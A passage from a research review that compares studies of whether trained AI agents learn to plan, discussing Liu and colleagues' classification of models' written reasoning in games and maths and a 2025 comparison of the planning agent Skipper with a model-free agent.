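| McKee and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Scores on new and familiar levels |
| Choe and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Ratings and completed tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | One game | Three games | Benchmarks and written reasoning |
| *Forge* | Three kinds | Ten kinds | No | No | Benchmarks |

Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring planning. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning that a model wrote in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to maths problems. Late in training, 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions contained case-by-case analysis, such as comparing the results of folding and calling in poker. Such analysis is a step towards comparing possible actions. But a model can write out alternatives without using them to choose, and the researchers did not alter the reasoning to see whether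 the choice changed.

Scores on new tasks can't show whether an agent has learned to plan. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares Skipper, an agent with planning built in, with a model-free agent. The model-free agent generalized about as well as Skipper only when it trained on a different task in every episode. It may have learned to plan, or it may have learned habits broad enough to cover the new tasks.
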